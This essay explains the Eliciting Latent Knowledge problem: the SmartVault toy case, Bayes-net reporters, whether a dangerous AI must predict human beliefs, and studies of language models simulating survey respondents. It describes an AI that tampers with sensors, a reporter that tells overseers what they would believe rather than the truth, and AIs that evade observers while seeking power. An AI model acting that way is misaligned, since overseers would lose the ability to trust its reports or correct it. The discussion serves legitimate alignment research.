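# Would a capable AI model people accurately, and does it reason like a Bayes net?

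## What are the two assumptions, and where do they come from?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Researchers still use their vocabulary. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under several levels of oversight at once, describes the problem in the same terms.

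The ARC argument depends heavily on two assumptions about how a capable AI works. The first is that the AI can predict accurately what people will believe. The second is that it reasons by doing inference in a Bayes net, which is a graph of variables linked by probabilities. Neither is obviously true of the networks that companies train today. Their role in the argument is easiest to see in the toy scenario that Christiano and colleagues built.

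### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI operates them, and the owners watch the room through a camera.

The AI chooses its actions with the help of a predictor, which is a trained model. Given the video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, the predictor outputs what the camera will show next if the vault carries them out. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted videos rate highly. Nobody has to understand the actions, because people only judge how things look at the end.

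That is also the design's weakness, because an action sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false image, can earn the same rating as one that stops the thief. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, gives a more everyday example in which the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. More cameras and more careful raters would help, and Christiano and colleagues support both, but they do not want the owners' safety to depend on installing sensors faster than the owners' AI finds ways around them.

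The predictor itself offers another way out. Suppose it forecasts, correctly, that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has left with the real one. It could hardly get this right without taking account of whatever keeps the image on the screen. So information about the tampering is somewhere in its computation, even though its output is only a video in which all looks well. This is latent knowledge: information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not state in its outputs. (The word "latent" invites the question "hidden from whom?". Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, note that the original leaves this open, and they settle on the people who ask the questions. The AI may observe the fact directly or may only infer it.)

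To get at this information, ARC adds a reporter, which is a second model or an added output that learns to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. In the simplest design, it is a second "head" on the same network, so it shares all the computation used to work out the situation. The owners can then ask whether the diamond is still in the room. If the reporter is honest, they can reject every plan for which the answer is no, even if they don't understand how the trick would have worked.

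### When a model counts as knowing something

All this talk of what a model "knows" needs some discipline, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition. What they offer is a list of features. If a model gives one answer when another was better, and all of these features hold, they take that as strong evidence that the model knew better:

- The question is plainly about something in the real world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and it is just as plain in the relevant training examples.
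- The two answers are very different from each other.
- The thing in question has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The AI understands how people use the words. It can do tasks that require predicting what people would say about the matter, hypothetical cases included, and it would answer correctly wherever people can judge for themselves and a correct answer improves its score.
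- The thing in question matters to the model's training objective: had the facts been different, different outputs would have scored well.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking helps to cause the model's good score.
- On the particular input, the model's output scores much better than it would if the worse answer were the true one, and it does so because of that same feature.

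A diamond swapped for a fake is a clear case. The question is simple, the yes and no answers describe clearly different situations, and a predictor that ignored the swap would get later frames wrong. Slowly replacing the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms over many years would be murkier. ARC sets such cases aside, which is why it calls its problem "narrow". It wants a reporter that never gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question, and it leaves the final verdict on whether a model "really knew" to human judgment. That standard is imprecise, but tolerable while the failures under discussion are as obvious as a missing diamond.

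### Bayes nets and inference

So far we have treated the predictor as a black box. We need to describe what its internal state contains before we can say what an honest reporter would do with that state. A Bayes net is one way to describe it.

A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it, with no loops. Each variable has a probability distribution given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Together these define one joint distribution over everything:

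P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that one multiplies the terms for i = 1 up to n.

A four-node net is enough to model the vault. Let X be some feature of the action sequence, T the event that the vault tampers with the camera, D the event that it successfully defends the diamond, and V the event that the diamond looks safe on video. Arrows run from X to T, and from T and D to V. The formula is then P(X, T, D, V) = P(X) · P(T | X) · P(D) · P(V | T, D).

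Sampling from such a net is easy. One draws a value for each node that has no parents, then works down the arrows. For example, one draws X, then T from its distribution given that X, then D, then V. Each node needs one draw, so a net with a million nodes takes a million draws.

Inference runs the other way. It means computing the probabilities of unobserved variables from observed ones, for instance the probability of tampering given that the diamond looks safe:

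P(T | V) = P(T, V) / P(V)

Both terms on the right are sums over every combination of values for the remaining variables. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations, 30 have about a billion, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Drawing samples and discarding those that disagree with the observation does not solve the problem, because a detailed observation, such as a particular video, almost never comes up by chance. Algorithms that exploit missing edges in the graph do much better on many nets, but no known algorithm is fast on all of them. Christiano and colleagues give encryption as an extreme case. Drawing a message and a key and then encrypting the message is quick, but recovering the message from the ciphertext can be infeasible.

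In ARC's picture, the predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the distribution of all the other nodes given these, and reads off the second part of the video. But the first part of the video is an effect of the room's hidden state, so the predictor has to reason from effect back to cause, which is the hard direction, before it can reason forward. For simplicity, ARC suggests imagining that the predictor lists every possible world, but regards some approximate method as more realistic.

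### Two reporters with the same training score

ARC also models people as reasoning with a Bayes net, but one with different nodes from the predictor's. The predictor's net might have a node for what occupies each point in space. A person's net might have a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". This difference between an AI's basic concepts and people's is called ontology mismatch. When ARC announced the work, it described mapping from one model of the world to the other as the core difficulty.

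ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has inferred into values for the human nodes. In the example, it would go through the points in space, find the diamond, and look up which human category that location falls under. If the predictor has inferred that the diamond is in the robber's pack, the direct translator reports that, whatever the video shows.

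The reporter that ARC fears is the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and then does inference in the human's net to find what a person would conclude from them. An earlier post of Christiano's, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, writes the two side by side. Let q be a question and ω the observations. Let P and P′ be the human's and the AI's probabilities over histories of the world (s and s′), let O and O′ give the observations each history would produce, and let c be the map from the AI's concepts to human ones. Then, in slightly condensed notation:

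- Direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))
- Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The map c appears in the first line but not the second, so the human simulator never has to learn how the AI's concepts relate to ours.

Training does not obviously distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. The natural strategy is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be confident about, such as those where a weak AI is in control and its attempts at tampering are obvious, and to hope that it generalises. If the labels contain no errors, the person's conclusion matches what really happened on every training example, and in cases this simple the predictor has reached the same conclusion. The direct translator outputs the predictor's conclusion and the human simulator outputs the person's, so both fit the data perfectly. Their answers differ only after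 training, when a stronger AI finds a plan that fools people.

If the labels contain errors, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the errors while the direct translator is marked down for correct answers. Christiano and colleagues set this case aside. They think careful labelling could make errors rare enough to ignore, and that the two would still score equally well.

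Friedl and colleagues have since proved versions of both halves of this reasoning, using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for decisions and goals. One of their examples is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The data don't determine whether it learns to answer "is this code correct?" or "would the engineer call it correct?", and the two differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal under all changes of circumstance ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. This second result covers any method that judges a model by its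 behaviour alone, but it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model or otherwise tilt training towards honesty. Equal capability also doesn't mean that training will produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, would find.

### What the two reporters say about the same vault

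An example in Christiano and colleagues' appendix illustrates the difference with numbers. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Across typical action sequences, the vault stops the robber 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond looks safe in either case, or about 2% of the time.

Some action sequences have an innocuous-looking feature X, such as repeated access to one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt neighbouring memory and, eventually, the camera feed, so for these sequences it puts the probability of tampering at 49%. A person can notice X but sees no significance in it, and still puts tampering at 1%. Both put a successful defence at 1%.

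The direct translator passes on the predictor's figures of 49% for tampering and 1% for defence. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%, and the chance that the diamond looks safe is 1 − (0.51 × 0.99), or about 50%.

The human simulator gets its figures in two steps. It first asks what a person would conclude from each video. If the diamond is gone, the person concludes that there was neither tampering nor a successful defence. If the diamond looks safe, one or the other must have happened, and to the person they are equally likely:

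P(tampering | looks safe, X) = 1% / 2% = 50%

The same holds for defence. The second step is to average over the predicted videos. Half of them show a safe diamond, so the simulator's overall probability of tampering is 50% × 50% + 50% × 0% = 25%, and its probability of defence is also 25%.

| Given X | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Diamond looks safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, before seeing the video | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
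| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 50% |

(The original gives 0.5% for the human simulator's chance of both. That is the share among videos in which the diamond looks safe, and it needs halving like the other figures. Nothing in the argument turns on it.)

The last column is the same for both reporters because both use the predictor's forecast of what the camera will show, but they explain that footage differently. For an owner considering a particular plan, the gap is wider than in the averages. Given X and a diamond that looks safe, the probability of tampering is about 99% according to the predictor and 50% according to the human simulator.

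The simulator's answers also contain a suspicious correlation. If tampering and defence were independent at 25% each, both would occur about 6% of the time, but the simulator's figure is 0.25%. To a person looking at a safe diamond, either explanation makes the other unnecessary, so the two rarely appear together. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for such correlations, but they do not count this as a solution because a reporter could simulate the human first and then adjust its answers to hide the correlation.

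### Where each assumption enters

ARC's research method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a coherent scenario in which that strategy could produce a dishonest reporter. If the scenario survives the builder's objections, the builder has to abandon the strategy and propose another, however unlikely the scenario is.

The breaker's standard counterexample, the human simulator, depends on the first assumption, which is that a capable AI contains, or can feasibly form, a model of a human that takes a question and a set of observations and returns what a person would conclude, accurately enough to match people's labels throughout training. To score well in training, the AI needs this accuracy only in cases people judge correctly. The harm comes when the reporter keeps reporting what people would believe in cases they judge wrongly.

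The argument uses this assumption twice. The first use is in the list of criteria for knowing. If a system could not predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms, it might have misunderstood the question, so a wrong answer would not show that it was withholding what it knew. The second use is in the human simulator, which is a realistic alternative only if the reporter can reproduce human inference. In the worked example, the simulator reaches 25% only by using the person's mistaken figure of 1%.

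The origin of the human model is less settled. In another of Christiano's earlier posts, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, it comes from the predictor, because people are part of the world and a good enough model of the world already predicts them. The reporter only has to point to the right place in the predictor. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues instead that a reporter has to know how people think in order to translate for them at all. Christiano and colleagues don't need a claim that strong, since their direct translator requires a definition of each human concept but not the whole pattern of human reasoning. They expect a real predictor to model people well, but they build their main counterexamples around a reporter that models people on its own, because that requires fewer assumptions about the predictor.

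The second assumption is that the predictor makes its forecasts by exact or approximate inference in a Bayes net. Its internal state would then encode a probability distribution over nodes, and any tampering it relies on would show up in that distribution. People are also assumed to reach their conclusions by inference in a net of their own. This assumption enters earlier than the first, in the definitions. It gives "what the predictor has concluded" a definite meaning and allows translation to be defined as functions from one set of nodes to another. Without some such assumption, we could not say what the direct translator does or be sure that there was an honest reporter for training to find. Even with it, Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say in general what these functions are or why they should exist. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving the agent's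 model and the real environment the same variables, so their theorems address the choice between reporters but not how to translate.

Christiano and colleagues defend the second assumption, that reasoning works like a Bayes net, as a simple case that a sound training strategy should handle. They expect any actual predictor to be far messier. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano adds that he does not think human cognition works like a Bayes net either.

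## Must a dangerous AI be able to predict what people believe?

The human simulator is only a threat if the AI can predict fairly accurately what people will believe, and a sceptic may doubt that a given AI can. One reply is that an AI without this ability would not be very dangerous. People will watch for signs that an AI is taking power from them and try to stop it, so an AI that gets past them has probably thought about what they will notice.

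### The argument from danger

In steps, the argument runs:

1. To do serious harm to people who would resist, an AI has to anticipate what they will do.
2. What people do depends on what they believe, so anticipating them requires predicting their beliefs.
3. An AI that cannot predict people's beliefs therefore poses little risk of this kind.

The conclusion applies only to dangerous AIs, so a capable but harmless one might still predict people badly. This is enough for eliciting latent knowledge because, by this argument, an AI that cannot predict how people talk cannot outmanoeuvre the people questioning it, though it may give them wrong answers by mistake.

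Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about AIs that plan far ahead. They imagine an AI that looks after people by acting on what their future selves will want, though they don't expect it to predict those wants in any detail. But a hostile AI that seeks lasting power has to work out how present actions lead to future influence, and an equally able friendly AI can use the same reasoning to see that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. If no AI can reason that far ahead, then none can seize the distant future, and the friendly one can attend to nearer concerns. In both cases the friendly AI has enough foresight. They require only "a minimum bar of competence for reasoning about humans", which is far less than a human simulator needs.

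Eliciting Latent Knowledge is more confident about present-day people, and says a realistic predictor "already needs to have a good model of human behavior". The remark comes in an appendix on whether the reporter could reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, and the appendix doesn't argue for it. One plausible argument is that guards, owners and robbers walk in and out of the vault, and a predictor that cannot tell what they will do next will get the video wrong. So learning how people behave around vaults would help it much more than learning what they think about inflation.

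### Four ways to model a person

"Predicting beliefs" can mean several things, and the argument from danger supports some of them better than others. Suppose a guard watches the vault's video feed at night, and the AI plans to corrupt the feed through repeated access to one location in memory. The AI might be able to:

- predict the guard's behaviour (she will stay at her desk until six);
- predict her stated beliefs (if someone asks, she will say that the diamond is safe);
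- attribute the right beliefs to her (she really does think it is safe);
- reproduce her process of thought (she looks at the picture, wonders about tampering, notices the odd memory accesses, thinks nothing of them and relaxes).

An AI can have one of these abilities without the others. Anyone who has watched the guard for a month may predict that she will stay at her desk without knowing what she is thinking. A guard who has taken a bribe will say the diamond is safe even though she knows it is gone.

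An AI can also predict what someone believes without thinking as they do. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and who will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, it is clear that the owners will not believe the diamond has been stolen, even though the robber may still not steal it. Predicting their belief requires an understanding of the camera, but very little understanding of the owners.

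Skill at reasoning about people also doesn't guarantee the right answer, because the answer depends on facts about the particular person. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses Hubinger as an example. A language model that learns that he has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area might conclude that he wanted to go home to his family. If it also knew that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might suspect an earthquake instead.

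An AI could even predict what people say without anything inside it that corresponds to a belief. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-run forecasts using alien principles of sociology that don't involve individual beliefs or preferences. They think it should still be good at predicting what individuals say, because its principles can be translated into predictions about individuals.

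ARC's two statements concern different abilities. The remark about a "good model of human behavior" is about behaviour, while the condition for understanding a question is about stated beliefs. Under that condition, a model understands a question if it can predict people's answers to "essentially arbitrary hypothetical questions" about what the words mean. This is a sensible standard, because an AI that could predict what the guard would say about a glass replica, a hologram and a diamond cut in half would have little left to misunderstand about her use of "diamond".

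The argument from danger comes nowhere near showing that an AI would meet that standard. To get past the guard, the AI only has to know how she will react to the plan it carries out. It doesn't need to know her views on holograms unless the plan involves one. ARC offers its condition as sufficient, not necessary, so an AI that doesn't meet it may still understand the question.

The human simulator needs to predict stated beliefs because its training labels are things people have said. Any method that gives the same answers would get the same training score, so the simulator doesn't have to reproduce a person's process of thought, although ARC's description of it as running inference in a person's Bayes net may suggest otherwise.

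### What behaviour leaves open

Predicting what people do is a separate problem from attributing preferences to them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a complete record of someone's behaviour does not determine both what they want and how rational they are.

They represent a person by a policy π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. They then try to split π into a reward function R, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner p, which stands for how the person turns wants into actions. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. The trouble is that very different pairs fit. Let R_π be a reward for doing exactly what π does. Then all of these reproduce the person's behaviour perfectly:

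- a fully rational planner with reward R_π, so that the person wants everything they do and never makes a mistake;
- a fully anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, with reward −R_π;
- a planner that ignores its reward and simply acts out π, with a reward of zero everywhere.

We would accept the description that the guard wants to protect the diamond and sometimes makes mistakes, but it fits no better than these do.

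Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair that fits, as scientists do with theories, doesn't solve this problem. Anyone can compute π from a fitting pair, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. The three strange pairs are within a small constant of that limit, since each consists of π plus a few lines of code. The sensible description also has to specify which actions count as mistakes, so it is probably more complex, and a preference for simplicity would count against it.

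The difficulty is also practical. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, points out that people pursue their goals imperfectly and nobody knows exactly how they fall short, so one cannot just program in the right planner, or model of how people act on their goals. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the goals together from simulated agents with artificial biases moving around small grids. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the losses from replacing an exact planner with a learned, approximate one outweighed the gains.

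Beliefs add a further unknown. In standard decision theory, a person with probabilities P over states of the world s, and utilities U, chooses the action a that maximises

∑ P(s) · U(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. Now take any other probabilities P′, as long as none of them is zero, and define new utilities U′(a, s) = U(a, s) · P(s) / P′(s). Every sum stays the same, so the person makes the same choices. Economists know this as the problem of state-dependent utility.

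Suppose the vault's owner can pay 1 unit for an inspection that prevents any loss from tampering. The owner may think that tampering has a probability of 1% and would cost 200 units, or that it has a probability of 50% and would cost 4 units. The expected loss is 2 units either way, so the owner pays for the inspection, and an observer who sees only the payment cannot tell which belief the owner holds.

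None of this stops an AI from predicting people. If π covers speech as well as action, then an AI that has learned π can predict the owner's answer to any question, including "how likely is tampering?", which is all the human simulator needs. The theorem matters to someone who hopes to find a part of an AI that represents what the owner believes, as distinct from what the owner will say. Training on prediction alone does not force an AI to divide behaviour into beliefs, wants and mistakes the way we would.

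People constantly attribute beliefs to one another, usually well enough, because they share assumptions, such as that others usually mean what they say and don't want to lose their valuables. An AI that learns from human writing will encounter these assumptions constantly and may well adopt them. But the assumptions don't follow from people's behaviour, and neither does the decision to trust what people write about their own minds.

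### What the theorems about world models establish

The argument from danger is informal, and a theorem supporting it would make it stronger. The oldest candidate is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, from the 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If that title were true in the everyday sense of "model", an AI that kept people under control would have to contain a model of people.

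Conant and Ashby prove something much weaker. In their setup, a regulator responds to a system's state s with a response r, and s and r together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that they minimize its entropy. Conant and Ashby show that the simplest of these always gives the same response to the same state, so that r = h(s) for some function h. This function is all they mean by a model. A door that locks whenever a sensor detects movement has a model in this sense, even though it can't predict anything about burglars.

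In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth changes the original theorem's set-up to get a result closer to what its title suggests. The regulator receives data X about a hidden state S and must condense the data into a summary M. It then learns which of many tasks it faces and must respond using M alone. Suppose the tasks are so varied that whenever two sets of data give different probabilities for S, the best response to at least one task differs. Then a regulator that always responds optimally must keep the whole distribution P(S | X) in its summary, which can fairly be called a Bayesian model. However, the result depends on the variety of the tasks. If S includes what the guard believes, but no task depends on those beliefs, the regulator can leave them out of M and perform just as well.

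Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further in *General agents contain world models* (2025), because their agent need not be perfect. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain next state. The agent accepts goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. Then anyone who can observe how the agent chooses can work out an estimate P̂ that satisfies, for n greater than 1,

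|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Roughly, one offers the agent a choice between two goals: that the action leads to that next state at most k times in a series of attempts, or that it does so more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely, so one can infer its estimate of P by varying k and seeing where its choice switches. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at single-step goals (n = 1), its policy need not reveal anything useful about P.

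If δ is 10% and goals have 51 steps, the estimate for an event that happens half the time is off by at most about 0.11. For an event with a probability of 1%, such as tampering in the earlier example, the bound is about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. Lowering that bound to 0.005 takes goals of nearly a thousand steps. The agent "contains" a world model in the sense that we can recover one from its choices, but this doesn't show what the network computes to make those choices.

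The theorem lets us infer that an agent can predict people if it is good at influencing them, but not if it merely has general technical competence. A sceptic would question that second inference. If people are part of the environment, then "every goal" includes getting the guard to leave her desk, or getting her to say that the diamond is safe. An agent that is good at all of those must have accurate expectations about how she responds. But if an agent's tasks are all about circuit design, we would have to offer it bets on the guard to recover its expectations about her, and its skill with circuits doesn't guarantee that it would bet well.

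Beliefs cause another problem, because the agent in the theorem sees the whole state of the world and nobody can see a belief. Counting everything the guard has ever seen as part of the state, and asking how she will act or speak given that history, doesn't fit the theorem either, because the agent must be able to return to any state and histories never repeat. The theorem also requires rules that stay the same, but a guard whom the AI has fooled once may react differently the next time.

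### Harm that takes little insight into people

The theorems don't support the argument's premises, and the first premise is open to an obvious objection. Many things, such as viruses, do enormous harm without predicting what anyone will think or do. So an AI with a narrow talent for biology or engineering might be very dangerous and still be very bad at predicting people.

Part of the reply is that the argument concerns an AI acting against people on its own initiative. If a terrorist uses a biology model to design a pathogen, the terrorist does the planning and supplies the understanding of other people. The harm could be terrible, but this risk is mostly different from the risk from latent knowledge.

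Most harmful plans take time and need cooperation. Even with a brilliant design for a weapon, an AI still needs a laboratory, materials, and operators who don't switch it off. Somebody might notice something at each of these points, so unless the AI is very lucky, it has to predict what they will conclude.

I think this reply works for an AI whose advantage over people is moderate, and gets weaker as the advantage grows.

 

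Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the vault's camera software. Someone operating the vault exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. To fool the observer this way on purpose, the operator has to guess which weaknesses the observer will think of. A superhuman AI could instead use a fault in the transistors that depends on physics nobody has discovered. That would fool every observer, and all the AI would need to know about them is that they haven't discovered this physics.

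An AI might not have to try to hide anything. Christiano and colleagues describe a future in which AIs are building a complicated factory in Tanzania that people understand too poorly to tell whether it makes deadly nanodrones. Overseers who can't follow a plan won't raise the alarm about it, whether or not the AI has thought about them. And if the harm happens quickly enough, it may be over before anyone's beliefs can affect it.

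The SmartVault can do harm with very little insight into people. Its search can select a plan to swap the diamond for a fake because the predicted video rates well, and no part of the system has to represent the owners' belief that the diamond is safe. The system does predict people in a limited sense, because the owners gave it a model that predicts a human's rating. But that model maps a video directly to a score.

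Other harms require detailed knowledge of minds. In another of ARC's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. This would require an extraordinary model of the viewer. How well an AI needs to model people therefore depends on what it is trying to do and how much more capable than people it already is.

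### AI built without human models

Several researchers have proposed deliberately keeping knowledge of people out of AI systems. Kumar and Garrabrant make the general case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their term "human models" covers anything a system learns from expressions of people's values, such as stated preferences, behaviour or approval, as well as attempts to imitate other aspects of human thought. The SmartVault's rating model is a human model by this definition. Kumar and Garrabrant advise caution about advanced AI designs that rely on human models and want more work on designs that don't, alongside the usual approaches. They acknowledge that avoiding human models looks difficult.

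Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier described a "behaviorist genie" on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment. This AI would understand material objects and technology but model human minds in no more detail than it has to. It is named after the psychologists who refused to discuss what goes on inside the head. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for the idea was that such an AI would be less able to manipulate its programmers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes Hubinger's "STEM AI", which is trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while its developers use interpretability tools to check that it isn't modeling anything else. Hubinger hoped that an AI without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick us.

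These proposals rely on the argument from danger, since they treat ignorance of people as a source of safety. But they cast doubt on the broader assumption that a *capable* AI will predict people accurately. A STEM AI that could design a fusion reactor but had no idea what people mean by "safe" might well make honest mistakes when it answers questions about safety.

Leaving people out of the predictor's training would not get rid of the human simulator. To question a STEM AI, one would have to attach a reporter and train it on human answers. These answers are evidence about people, so the reporter could learn to imitate the people who gave them. Christiano and colleagues note that this version of the problem arises for predictors in any domain.

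It is also hard to keep an AI from learning about people. Textbooks, source code and engineering standards are full of clues about the people who wrote them and what they find easy or confusing. If people inspect how a system reasons and correct it, their corrections also teach it something about what they look for. A developer who wants to keep the system ignorant of people may have to give up some of the oversight that would have made it safer.

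The field has mostly built language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this pushes the models towards representing both the writers and their surroundings. They compare the process that collects the training data to a camera pointed at the world. What someone writes depends on their situation, so a model that represented only the author could not predict the text well. They expect a capable model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, which help less in predicting the next word. They also note that a model cannot learn about anything that never reaches the camera, which presumably includes many beliefs that people keep to themselves. How well current models predict people has to be tested by experiment.

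### Being able to predict people and actually doing it

Even if a dangerous AI must be able to predict what people believe, it may not be doing so at any given moment. A predictor can forecast that a vault will be empty without predicting what its owners will think. This matters less for ARC's purposes than it might seem. ARC's condition for a model to understand a question is that it can predict people's answers, so an unused ability counts. The human simulator also doesn't need the predictor to already be predicting the owners' beliefs, because training on the owners' answers rewards the reporter for predicting those beliefs.

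The gap between not thinking about people and being unable to matters more for safety proposals that depend on the AI's ignorance of people. Interpretability tools might show that a STEM AI is not thinking about people today without showing that it couldn't start. An AI that can work out how a new material behaves from a few experiments might do the same with its operators, if it had the chance to watch them and a reason to do so.

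Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI could help catch errors in the training labels by pointing out ways in which a person might be wrong. They expect this to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict events, human judgments and the truth, because it "must have a relatively clear model of human inferences". That may well be right, but an AI could use shortcuts to predict what people conclude without knowing how they reach those conclusions.

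An AI can also be dangerous with less accurate predictions than a human simulator needs to win in training. A burglar who can predict the guard nine times out of ten is dangerous, but a reporter that predicts the training labels that often will lose to a direct translator that matches them all. Christiano and colleagues consider data sets of a billion examples without a single error. So the argument from danger cannot show that an AI's human model is good enough for the human simulator to win.

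The simulator's task is easier than these figures suggest, because people get the training examples right. On those examples, an AI can predict what people believe almost perfectly by working out what is true, even if it poorly understands how people go wrong. It is much harder to predict what such a reporter would say about a case that fools people, since it might give the truth, the human mistake, or a mistake of its own.

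## How well do current AI models predict people, and where is that knowledge held?

Most of the evidence comes from social science, where researchers hope to save time and money by asking a language model how people would answer a survey. A model can predict a group's answers accurately without accurately predicting each member's. If 60% of guards would trust the camera, a model that predicts 60% is exactly right about the group, but it may be unable to identify which guards would distrust it.

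### Group averages

Language models are good at forecasting the results of experiments on public opinion. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the difference between the two groups' average answers is the treatment effect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample's answers under each condition and used the difference between the averages as the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at r = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and human forecasters did no better.

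The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply remembering results. The correlation was lower on 15 "megastudies" with 606 effects in total, but it was about as high as for pooled expert forecasts.

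A high correlation means the model can distinguish strong effects from weak ones, but the sizes it predicts can still be wrong. Tripling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, and GPT-4 did systematically overestimate effect sizes. It also does worse on interactions, where one influence depends on another. *The AI interviewer* reports a test on 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

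Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of treatment effects either. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used a study of 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. They asked three language models to predict participants' answers from their profiles. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' predictions were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for two standard regression models fitted to real answers. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Li and Ji then chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, as a researcher without experimental data would. This made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

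Behaviour was the hardest thing to predict. Among the real participants, belief in climate change barely correlated with taking action (r = 0.11). Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt, so the model overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. When Li and Ji reversed the persuasive force of a message, the model's predictions of attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but its predictions of action followed no consistent pattern. All three models in this study are small and old by 2026 standards, so we can't infer much about today's best models from the size of the errors. The finding that a model can look right on one measure and be wrong on the other is more likely to last.

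### Individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, set out to simulate particular people. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, the researchers give this material to Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 Anthropic model, and have it answer as each person would. The main test used 150 core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the answers to these questions and dropped questions that substantially overlapped with the interview.

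| Method | Share of answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes a score of 0.86 for an earlier version of these interview-based simulations, and the new version scores 0.92 by the same calculation. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would score 0.75. The interviews and surveys therefore take Claude about two thirds of the way from that baseline to people's own consistency.

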